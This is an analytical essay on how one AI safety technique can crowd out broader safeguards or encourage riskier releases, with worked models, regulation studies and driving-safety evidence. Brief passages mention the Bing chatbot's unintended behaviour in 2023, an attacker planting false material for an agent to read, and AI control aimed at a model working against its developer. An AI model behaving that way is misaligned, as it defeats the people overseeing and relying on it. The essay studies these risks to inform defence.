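# When One Safety Technique Replaces Broader Safeguards in AI Development

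## What it means for one safeguard to replace others

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to "verified adults" as the company rolled out age checks more fully, according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI still had not set a launch date for it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

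The announcement introduced a new protective measure and loosened an older one. AI developers sometimes treat other techniques the same way, using a filter, an automated reviewer or an isolated test environment as a reason to do less of something else. Whether the overall risk falls or rises depends on what the technique catches and what the developer gives up.

### Terms

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure. Safeguards include filters and other technical measures, tests before release, staff reviews, rules, and public commitments to hold a product back. A narrow technique, such as an age check, is a safeguard that acts on one kind of failure or at one point in development or use. Broad safeguards are the whole set of technical, organisational and policy measures that together cover many kinds of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide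 survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists measures as varied as content filters, user vetting, staged release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Substitution happens when a developer cuts, weakens or never builds other safeguards because it thinks a technique makes them unnecessary. It is hardest to observe when the safeguards were never built, since no team closes and no published rule changes. A complement leaves the value of other safeguards intact or raises it. Activity logs complement human review, for example, because a reviewer catches more with good logs than without them.

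A safety technique can replace existing safeguards or complement them, depending on how it is used. *Targeted test evaluation* describes three such roles for medical diagnostic tests. A replacement test takes the place of an existing test, an add-on test follows the existing test to improve accuracy, and a triage test comes first and determines which patients go on to the existing test. The same blood test could fill any of these roles, so researchers have to choose the role before they design a study of the test. Similarly, an AI filter may replace human review, run alongside it, or select the cases that humans see, and its measured accuracy has a different meaning in each arrangement.

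### Crowding out, risk compensation and misleading publicity

Crowding out occurs when an improvement in one safeguard leads people to put less effort into others. It overlaps with substitution, but it does not require anyone to judge the other safeguards unnecessary. For example, a company that moves four of its six reviewers to maintaining a new filter has crowded out review, even if everyone there still believes review matters.

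Risk compensation means using a system in riskier ways, or releasing it faster, because it has become safer. Exposure can grow this way even if every safeguard stays at full strength. Suppose a filter halves the share of dangerous requests that get an answer, and this reassures the developer enough to open the system to three times as many users. If the new users send dangerous requests at the same rate as the old ones, the number of harmful answers rises by 50%, even though the filter works as claimed.

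Misleading safety publicity is a different problem, in which a developer promotes a technique that does little. A good test of the technique will reveal this, but not crowding out or risk compensation, because a filter can score very well while the company dismisses its reviewers or triples its user base. A critic who suspects either has to look at staffing, rules and release decisions.

One announcement can involve both substitution and risk compensation. If a developer lifts a content rule because it now has an age check, that is substitution, since the content rule was a safeguard. If the developer also releases a more capable model sooner because of the check, that is risk compensation.

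Security researchers have debated similar effects among guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan proposed that adding guards can reduce security in three ways: errors common to all the guards, "social shirking" (each guard leans on the others) and overcompensation (the organisation takes larger risks because it feels protected). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Because the simulated system was generic, the results can show that a mechanism is coherent but not how often it affects real sites. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, similarly cautioned that Sagan's argument shows that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but leaves open whether more guards would still bring a substantial benefit. The claim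 that a filter could make an AI company careless likewise needs to be checked against what happened at the company.

### Defence in depth, with numbers

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it to the control of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infection substantially, although none works every time. In AI, the safeguards include measures outside the model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

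One reason to layer safeguards is that harm can come about in several ways. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools), gives the example of an attacker who plants false material in what an agent reads. Restricting the agent's actions cannot fully neutralise that attack, but the restrictions are still needed even if the agent reads accurately. The survey therefore treats the layers as complements and warns designers against choosing between them.

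Layers also help when they guard the same route. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a system with two checks, each of which misses 10%. The first check misses 100 requests. If the second check fails independently of the first, it misses 10 of those 100, so the pair misses 1% of the original requests.

Now a better check becomes available that misses only 5%, half the rate of either old check. If the developer replaces both old checks with it, 50 requests get through, five times as many as before.

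| Checks in place (all failing independently) | Harmful requests that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One old check | 100 |
| New check alone | 50 |
| Both old checks | 10 |
| New check and one old check | 5 |
| New check and both old checks | 0.5 |

To match the two old checks combined, the new check would need a miss rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate of either one. A press release could accurately compare the new check with "the previous filter" even if the change made the whole system worse.

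*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to a larger number of techniques. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% chance of failure, whereas ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a chance of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If the ten always fail together, the chance of failure is 10%, and nine of them add no protection. Such a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once, would also change the verdict in the example above. If the two old checks missed the same 100 requests, they would protect no better than one, and the new check alone would beat them.

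### The choice of baseline

In one row of the table, a developer adds the new check and drops one old check, which reduces failures from 10 per 1,000 to 5. That is half the risk under the old safeguards alone, but ten times the risk if the developer had kept all the old safeguards and added the new one, which would let through 0.5 per 1,000. The first comparison shows whether the change made users safer, and the second shows how much protection the developer gave up by removing a check it could have kept.

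Breast-cancer screening is a real case with the same structure. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared this with one radiologist plus an AI system. The radiologist and AI found 261 cancers, while the two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* classes the ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09) as non-inferior, meaning that the replacement was no worse than the old arrangement by more than a margin the researchers had accepted. The study also tested both radiologists with the AI as a third reader, and this combination beat conventional double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The results are therefore favourable for a clinic that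 wants to use one fewer radiologist without finding fewer cancers than it does today, but a clinic that could afford all three readers has to weigh the saving against the result for all three.

Some AI developers use another baseline and state their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. A developer using this measure can remove a safeguard and report almost no added risk if a competitor's model already gives the same harmful help. If the competitor reasons the same way, both companies remove their safeguards and neither reports much added risk.

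### When replacement is reasonable

Safeguards take money and time, and they get in the way of legitimate use. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes Altman as writing that earlier restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems. Adding layers makes this worse. If two independent checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and either one can block a request, together they block almost 4%. A single new check that matched the pair's miss rate and blocked only 1% of harmless requests would be better for everyone, and keeping the old pair out of caution would be hard to defend.

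Redundant checks are also candidates for removal. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which gives guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, suggests that when two tests give strongly correlated results, researchers may discuss omitting one of them. The correlation behind the common-cause problem is treated here as a possible reason to save money by dropping a test.

The best evidence that replacement can work comes from MASAI, the second large Swedish screening trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no significant increase in false positives and 44.2% less reading work. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the rate of interval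 cancers, which appear between screening rounds and so indicate what screening missed, was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The replacement was partial. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, so the trial doesn't show that clinics can do without radiologists.

MASAI had advantages that AI developers seldom have. The old arrangement was a written standard, the researchers could run old and new side by side, and missed cancers eventually become apparent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence of how well AI safeguards work across the range of real uses. A developer may well be right that a technique has made an older measure redundant, but it will usually have less evidence to prove it.

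### Enough for what?

A sufficiency claim is a claim that a technique is enough and, in its general form, that it is enough to make AI safe. Dung and Mai describe a "unitary model" of AI safety, the search for one extremely dependable technique. They reject it because catastrophic risks require a level of reliability that no single known technique provides. They also note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its approach to misuse. Evidence against the general claim therefore does little to undermine these companies' stated positions.

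The narrower claim is that a technique is enough for one particular decision. Altman made this kind of claim in his post when he wrote that OpenAI, having mitigated serious mental health issues and acquired new tools, could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He did not claim that ChatGPT is safe in general, and the only way to assess his claim is to ask which failures the restrictions had prevented and whether the new tools prevent the same ones. A safety case is the formal version of such a claim. In it, the developer must name a use and give a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

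Claims about single decisions are more modest and easier to test, but acting on several correct ones can make a system less safe. For example, one team at the developer with all three checks from the table proposes dropping the first old check. It correctly shows that the remaining two let through 5 requests per 1,000, compared with 10 before the new check was added. Another team correctly shows the same for dropping the second old check, assuming the first is still there. Each proposal passes, but if the developer carries out both, the new check alone lets through 50 requests per 1,000.

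This leaves three questions for AI development. The first is whether developers cut other safeguards because of a technique, or whether the two changes merely coincide. The second is whether such substitution increases the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards have acted. The third is how an outsider can tell, and this may be the hardest to answer in practice. Many developers now publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards they require at which level of model capability. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that there were still few outside assessments of whether companies follow these frameworks, that public information was scarce, and that no standardised external audit existed.

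## How a better technique can reduce spending on other safeguards

A developer that pays for its safeguards and for their failures has a financial reason to spend less on some safeguards once another improves. A simple model illustrates how strong this effect can be, though its numbers are not estimates for any company.

### A model of the spending decision

Suppose a developer has one narrow technique, such as a filter, and a set of other safeguards on the same failure route, so that harm occurs only if both the technique and the other safeguards fail. The technique fails with probability p. The other safeguards fail with probability e^(−x), where x is what the developer spends on them and e is about 2.718. Each extra unit of spending therefore removes about 63% of whatever failure probability is left. Harm costs the developer L, in the same units as x. The developer chooses x to make its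 expected total cost as small as possible:

p·L·e^(−x) + x

The first term is the expected cost of harm and the second is the spending. More spending reduces expected harm at a rate of p·L·e^(−x) per unit, so it is worthwhile until that rate falls to 1. Setting p·L·e^(−x) = 1 gives x = ln(pL), where ln is the natural logarithm. The residual risk, p·e^(−x), is then 1/L, which does not depend on the quality of the technique.

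If L = 1,000 and the technique fails 10% of the time, the developer spends 4.6 on other safeguards and the residual risk is 0.001. If the technique's failure rate then falls tenfold to 1%, the developer cuts other spending to 2.3 and the risk stays at 0.001. Had the developer kept spending 4.6, the risk would have fallen to 0.0001. Crowding out cancels the whole gain in safety, and the developer benefits instead from a lower total cost, which falls from 5.6 to 3.3.

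Keeping the extra 2.3 of spending would have reduced expected harm by only 0.9. If L covers all the harm, cutting the other safeguards is a sensible way to use a better technique, even though the system does not become safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* starts from a similar doubt about whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems, but it includes competition between AI developers. The model here leaves out both competition and risk compensation.

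The result holds only while pL is greater than 1. If L is 1,000 and the technique fails less than once in 1,000 times, no other safeguard on its route is worth buying. The developer then spends nothing on them, and the residual risk equals p, so any further improvement in the technique reduces the risk by the same proportion.

The exact cancellation also depends on the assumption that every unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining failures. If the other safeguards instead fail with probability 1/(1+x), each further unit removes a smaller proportion. The same tenfold improvement then cuts other spending from 9 to about 2.2 and the risk from 0.01 to about 0.003, so crowding out cancels only part of the gain. If each further unit removes a larger proportion, as with a review team that works well only above a certain size, a better technique can raise the risk even when the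 developer judges the technique correctly, because the cuts remove the most productive part of the spending.

### Overrating the technique

Now suppose the developer is wrong about p, believing that its technique fails 1% of the time when the true figure is 10%. It still spends 2.3 on other safeguards, but the residual risk is 0.01, ten times what it intended.

| Believed failure rate | True failure rate | Other spending | Residual risk | Expected harm plus spending |
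|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.6 | 0.001 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.3 | 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.3 | 0.01 | 12.3 |
| 10% | 1% | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 4.7 |

In general, the residual risk equals the true failure rate divided by the believed one, times 1/L, so a real improvement can make a system more dangerous if the developer overestimates it. Suppose a new filter reduces failures from 10% to 2%, but the developer believes the new rate is 1%. The developer then cuts other spending to 2.3, and the risk doubles from 0.001 to 0.002.

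Overrating a technique is also worse than underrating it. A developer that overrates its technique by a factor of ten has a total cost 6.7 higher than if it had known the true failure rate, while one that underrates it by the same factor loses only 1.4, on safeguards it didn't need. A developer unsure of the failure rate should therefore lean towards the higher estimate when deciding what to cut.

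### Safeguards on different routes

The model assumes that the technique and the other safeguards protect against the same thing, although many protect against different things. A filter on a chatbot can stop users from getting dangerous instructions, but it offers no protection against someone who steals the AI model and runs it without the filter. Preventing theft requires separate security measures.

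Let p₁ be the chance of harm through misuse and p₂ the chance of harm through theft, and suppose the two are independent. The developer avoids harm only if neither occurs, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Each percentage point taken off p₂ lowers the total risk by 1 − p₁ points. If misuse causes harm half the time, better security makes no difference in half of all cases, because the harm happens anyway. If the developer cuts p₁ from 0.5 to 0.1, each point taken off p₂ lowers the total risk by 0.9 points instead of 0.5.

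On a shared route the total risk is p₁ × p₂, and the same improvement has the opposite effect.

| Failure rate of the first safeguard | Fall in total risk per point off the second, same route | Fall in total risk per point off the second, different routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

Safeguards are therefore substitutes when they are on the same route and complements when they are on different routes. If security fails with probability e^(−x) and L is again 1,000, the best level of security spending is ln((1 − p₁)L), which rises from 6.2 to 6.8 when the filter improves. A developer that cut its security team because its filter had improved could not use the earlier model to justify the decision.

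The complementarity is strong only when the probabilities are high, as they are in the example. If p₁ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the value of cutting p₂ by one percentage point rises only from 0.99 to 0.999, which would hardly affect a budget. The formula also counts harm once, however many routes lead to it, which suits a catastrophe that can happen only once. When misuse and theft cause separate harms that add up, a better filter doesn't change the value of security, so it still gives no reason to cut security.

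Broad safeguards often protect against several kinds of harm. Staff who review conversations for misuse may also notice unintended model behavior. A better misuse filter makes their work less valuable for catching misuse but at least as valuable for catching unintended behavior, so a developer that considers only misuse when deciding how many reviewers to keep will cut too many.

### Unpaid harm, fixed budgets and minimum rules

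In the spending model, the developer pays for all the harm. Kolt (2024) argues in a law review article that organisations building AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. If the developer pays only a tenth of L, it acts as though L were 100. It then spends 2.3 on other safeguards with the 10% technique and nothing with the 1% technique. The risk is 0.01 in both cases, ten times as high as when the developer pays for all the harm.

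The case for letting the developer cut its spending also fails. Keeping the 2.3 units of spending would have reduced the risk to 0.001 and total expected harm by 9 units. The developer would have received only 0.9 units of that benefit, less than the 2.3 it saved, so the cut was still correct from its own point of view. Whether crowding out is a reasonable saving or a real loss therefore depends largely on who bears the harm.

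Budgets may not adjust as freely as the model assumes. A safety team may have a fixed sum for the year. If it keeps spending 4.6 on other safeguards, a tenfold better technique lowers the risk tenfold. But the team may also have to pay for the technique out of that sum. Monitoring a model, for instance, takes computing power and staff time. With 4.6 to spend in total, the improvement from 10% to 1% leaves the risk unchanged if the new technique costs 2.3 more than the old one. If it costs 3 more, only 1.6 remains for everything else and the risk doubles. A fixed budget can also make complements compete for money, since the team may pay for a better filter by cutting security, even though the better filter makes security more valuable.

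Some rules can limit crowding out. A rule requiring at least 3 units of other safeguards doesn't affect the developer with the 10% technique, which already spends 4.6. When the technique improves, the developer can cut its spending only to 3, and the risk falls by half, to 0.0005. A rule capping the residual risk at 0.001 would have allowed the full cut. It would also depend on a correct estimate of p, and an overrated technique would pass while the true risk was ten times the cap.

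### Several companies in one supply chain

One company often trains a general-purpose AI model, and others adapt it into products for customers. Each company can leave safety work to another, which cannot happen in a theoretical model with a single developer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then decide how much safety training to add and compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms lose money when the chatbot misbehaves, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

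Each firm has a target level of safety training and adds whatever the provider's work leaves missing. In an example with invented figures, if the target is 100 units, the firm adds 70 when the provider supplies 30, and 40 when the provider supplies 60. The total stays at 100 until the provider alone exceeds the target, at which point the firms stop investing and further work by the provider makes the product safer. This pattern is Tsoy's result, and it matches the single-developer model, including the point at which crowding out ends. It does not depend on one precise cost curve. The firm's reduction exactly cancels the provider's increase because the two contributions add together, which makes them substitutes from the start.

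The provider may also invest less than would be best even for the industry's own profits, because it negotiates fees with each firm separately. Its work benefits every firm, so the firms might gladly pay for more of it as a group, but separate negotiations don't raise that money. Dividing existing liability differently between the provider and the firms changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on. New liability can raise investment, but it also reduces everyone's profits, and investment may fall if much of the added cost is unavoidable.

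Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since accidents put a firm at a disadvantage. By contrast, in the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety tends to be lower when competitors are evenly matched. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions. In that model, pressure to raise performance leaves less to spend on safety, whereas Tsoy assumes that extra safety training does not make the product less useful. Tsoy's analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, such as embarrassing chatbot replies, that decline predictably with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risks, which are the harms developers are least likely to pay for.

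### When a minimum standard lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain, in which a general-purpose developer brings a model to some level of safety and a specialist company raises it further. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final safety level, and each company's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes.

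In the simplest example, without any rule, the general-purpose developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it further to 0.50. A regulator then requires the specialist, and nobody else, to reach at least 0.49. Final safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that minimum, because the general-purpose developer now does better by letting the specialist meet the minimum than under the old arrangement.

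A fall of 0.01 is small, and in that example the two companies also renegotiate how they share the revenue. The effect is larger and easier to see if they always split it equally. Without a rule, the general-purpose developer earns half of 0.50 and pays 0.25² for its safety work, which leaves 0.1875. If a rule sets the minimum at 0.38 and the general-purpose developer does no safety work, the specialist has to reach 0.38 alone and can still make a profit. The general-purpose developer then earns half of 0.38, or 0.19, and pays nothing. Because this is slightly more than before, it stops investing, and the final level of safety drops by about a quarter.

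Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so poor work by the general-purpose developer makes the product less safe and reduces revenue. Under the rule, the specialist must make up any shortfall below the minimum, so the two companies' efforts are now substitutes.

Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum safety requirement backfires only when it is at or below the level the market would have reached anyway, and that it does not backfire when it applies to the general-purpose developer alone. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can increase both safety and profit. With a minimum of 0.5 for the general-purpose developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both gain because each can invest without fearing that the other will do less.

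Tsoy does not find backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and lack of direct competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, the firms already make up for any shortfall, so requiring a minimum from them that is below their target gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. A minimum for the provider cannot lower total safety, but by the same formula, a modest one only shifts work from the firms to the provider. Neither paper uses data on what AI companies actually spend, so their disagreement rests on different assumptions. Both agree that a regulator who strengthens one company's safeguards should check how the others will respond.

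### Techniques chosen to satisfy someone else

All these models assume that a company buys safeguards for their effect on harm. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines when that assumption holds. It separates two ways to make a developer safer. Better "safety tech" provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness, and a larger "safety budget" means that the developer will sacrifice more usefulness for safety.

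The distinction works well for a developer that shares its critics' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. It also works when employees negotiate over safety, for example by threatening to quit, and the developer agrees to spend up to a fixed amount on changes. The employees can then choose the measures that reduce risk most for that amount. Because the developer has already committed the money, a cheaper technique leaves some for another safeguard, the opposite of crowding out. In the spending model, the developer keeps the saving.

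Redwood Research argues that if a developer acts to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, a technique's real safety value will have much less influence on whether the developer adopts it. Cost still matters, but so does whether the technique is easy to explain, whether outsiders can verify it and which groups happen to like it. For instance, risk assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their own audience, and the company will then work on those points.

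In the spending model, suppose a regulator accepts any system whose apparent risk is 0.001, and the developer can choose between two filters at the same price. The first is easy to demonstrate, and outsiders believe it fails 1% of the time, although it really fails 10% of the time. The second really fails 1% of the time, but it is hard to explain, and outsiders believe it fails 10% of the time. To satisfy the regulator, the developer needs to spend only 2.3 on other safeguards with the first filter, compared with 4.6 with the second, so it saves money by choosing the worse one. The true risk is then 0.01, a hundred times the 0.0001 that the better filter would have produced. Overrating a technique can therefore cause harm even when the developer knows the true failure rates and only the people it has to convince are mistaken.

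Redwood Research bases its argument on reasoning rather than a count of actual decisions, and it expects both kinds of situation to arise. It favours developing techniques that still work when a company adopts them without much sincerity. This is one reason for its interest in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developer. It argues that outsiders can test control measures more reliably than they can test whether a model has the intended goals.

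## How safer systems can lead to riskier releases

Besides replacing other safeguards, a better technique can lead a developer to release a more capable model, or to release it sooner or to more people. Researchers have studied this kind of risk compensation mostly in drivers. Their long debate about cars gives some idea of how large the effect can be and how easily something else can be mistaken for it.

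### Drivers in safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other protective features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without these rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. He was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

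Peltzman argued that drivers took more risks because crashes had become less dangerous to them. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that accidents became more common but less harmful, which left the number of driver deaths unchanged. Robertson (1977) describes the finding differently in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, saying that extra deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

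Nobody can observe the death rate a country would have had under other rules, so the result depends heavily on the data and on which factors the estimate includes. Robertson pointed to several studies that had found large reductions in occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Peltzman now calls his own study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect.

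*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a better test, in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking. Random assignment meant that cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars for themselves. The researchers hypothesised that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run, because it did not change how much risk drivers would accept. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

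Other evidence on ABS is harder to interpret. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners and received about 21,000 usable replies, covering 1,684 accidents. After adjusting for mileage, age, sex and other differences, they found about 3% fewer accidents with ABS, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% fewer to 7% more. A German study had projected that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10–15% of serious accidents.

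Either riskier driving or ignorance about ABS could explain that shortfall. Many drivers in the survey knew little about ABS, and those with ABS who understood it better reported fewer accidents. Men up to age 55 had about 16% fewer accidents with ABS, whereas women had about 18% more, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

The US road safety agency NHTSA noted that an increase in single-vehicle crashes had almost completely offset the benefit of ABS in cars. But when NHTSA lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, one with ABS and one without, it found no significant difference in how they drove. A safeguard can therefore protect people less than expected without anyone having become more reckless. The same may be true of an AI filter that blocks most harmful requests in tests but does not reduce harm after release.

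### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing removes some of these difficulties. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied races from 1972 to 1993 in NASCAR, the main American series. According to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel chose NASCAR because he could follow the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, as their cars became safer. The drivers became more reckless, but this offset only part of the benefit of safer cars. New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* reports that accidents rose but drivers became less likely to be injured.

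Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8%. If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, drivers keep about two-thirds of the improvement.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major racing safety rule led to more accidents on the track and greater risk for spectators and pit crews. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers fully offset the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

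### A model of the release decision

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled the same choice for an AI developer. The developer takes the amount of safety work, S, as given and decides how capable a system to release, C. (C can also stand for how widely the developer releases it.) It chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

The first factor is the probability of survival, meaning that the system causes no catastrophe. This probability decreases with capability and increases with safety work. The second factor is the developer's payoff if there is no catastrophe. Here k is the value of life without the system, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth zero. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each additional unit of C adds one unit of payoff.

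As C increases, the payoff rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer gains from more capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is below k, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain.

Let k be 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. If outside researchers double the safety work to 4, the developer chooses C = 3. Capability triples while safety work only doubles, so the developer's compensation more than cancels the benefit of the added safety work, and the chance of survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 0.47.

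The result depends on k. If k is zero, because the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, then C always equals S and survival stays at 0.37 no matter how much safety work is done. If k is positive, the first units of safety work reduce survival the most, because they turn a system too dangerous to release into one barely worth the risk.

The result also depends on a formula in which twice as much safety work lets the developer release a system twice as capable at the same risk. Some techniques, however, protect a modest system but fail on a powerful one. These give the developer no reason to release the powerful system, and Trammell recommends looking for them.

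So far, nothing has limited how much the developer can gain from capability. Now suppose C cannot go above 3, perhaps because a more capable system would cost more than it earned.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, capped at 3 | Survival, capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
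| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |

The developer reaches the capability cap when S is 4. It can't add more capability after that, so any further safety work raises the chance of survival. But S has to reach 6 before that chance is back to where it was at 2, and it never returns to 100%, which is what it was with no system.

The cap helps explain why compensation differs so much between activities. Almost nobody would fly if aircraft were as dangerous as the earliest ones, so the first safety improvements must have increased the number of crashes by leading more people to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because reckless flying would gain an airline little more than a few minutes and a slightly cheaper ticket. A racing driver, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster and is usually far from the point where extra speed is worthless. The gains probably shrink gradually rather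 than stopping at a fixed cap, which would leave a little compensation even near the limit.

Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial in practice. One reason is that a new safety technique reduces risk with no offset until a more capable system is released. Mistakes can increase risk, however. If the developer in the example believes S is 4 when it is really 2, it releases a system with C = 3, and the chance of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61.

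### When the public carries the risk

The developer in the model always benefits from more safety work. When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer's expected payoff increases from 1.2 to 1.9, even though a catastrophe becomes more likely. Accepting a higher risk in return for a much more useful system is a sensible trade for someone who shares the developer's values.

Suppose the public benefits from capability as much as the developer does but values life without the system at 4 instead of 1. Its payoff with no release is then 4. Its expected payoff from a release is 0.61 × 5, or 3.0, with S = 2 and C = 1, and 0.47 × 7, or 3.3, with S = 4 and C = 3. Both releases leave the public worse off than having no system. With S = 8 and capability capped at 3, its expected payoff is 4.8, so the release leaves it better off.

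In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this range a "dangerous valley". A very unsafe system stays unreleased because even a selfish developer would lose by releasing it, and releasing a very safe one benefits almost everyone. Between the two, the system is safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it, but still too risky for society. They add that the same problem can arise before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a dangerous model.

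Most of the proposed remedies target the release decision rather than the safety work. For example, a regulator who shared the public's values would refuse to license the system with C = 3 until safety work reached about 5.4. Another recommendation is to limit how many organisations can release high-risk systems, partly by protecting models from theft, because a single reckless organisation is enough to put everyone in the valley.

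Guest and colleagues describe a related problem in which safety work creates a false sense of security. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved in blatantly unintended ways in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with existing training methods, but they suggest it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The episode did little harm and alerted many people to the problem, whereas the methods might have hidden the problem and then failed on more capable systems. Even so, they expect work on making AI behave as intended to be highly beneficial overall if the institutions supporting it guard against these problems.

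### Competing developers

Trammell's model has a single developer, while the safety-performance tradeoff model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe has several competing companies. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of it. Each company chooses how much risk to accept, and a company that accepts more can expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough that every company knows about makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies push performance further to beat their rivals, which can cancel out the entire safety benefit.

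Companies that have reached the limit where better performance is prohibitively expensive are again an exception. For them, a safety improvement always reduces risk. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, because careless companies are already at the limit. With more careful companies, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only large ones are sure to help.

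The two models differ on how bad compensation can get. In Trammell's, safety work typically lowers the chance of survival when k is positive and the developer is far from the cap. In the tradeoff model, safety work lowers that chance only if two restrictive assumptions hold, that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination very unlikely in practice.

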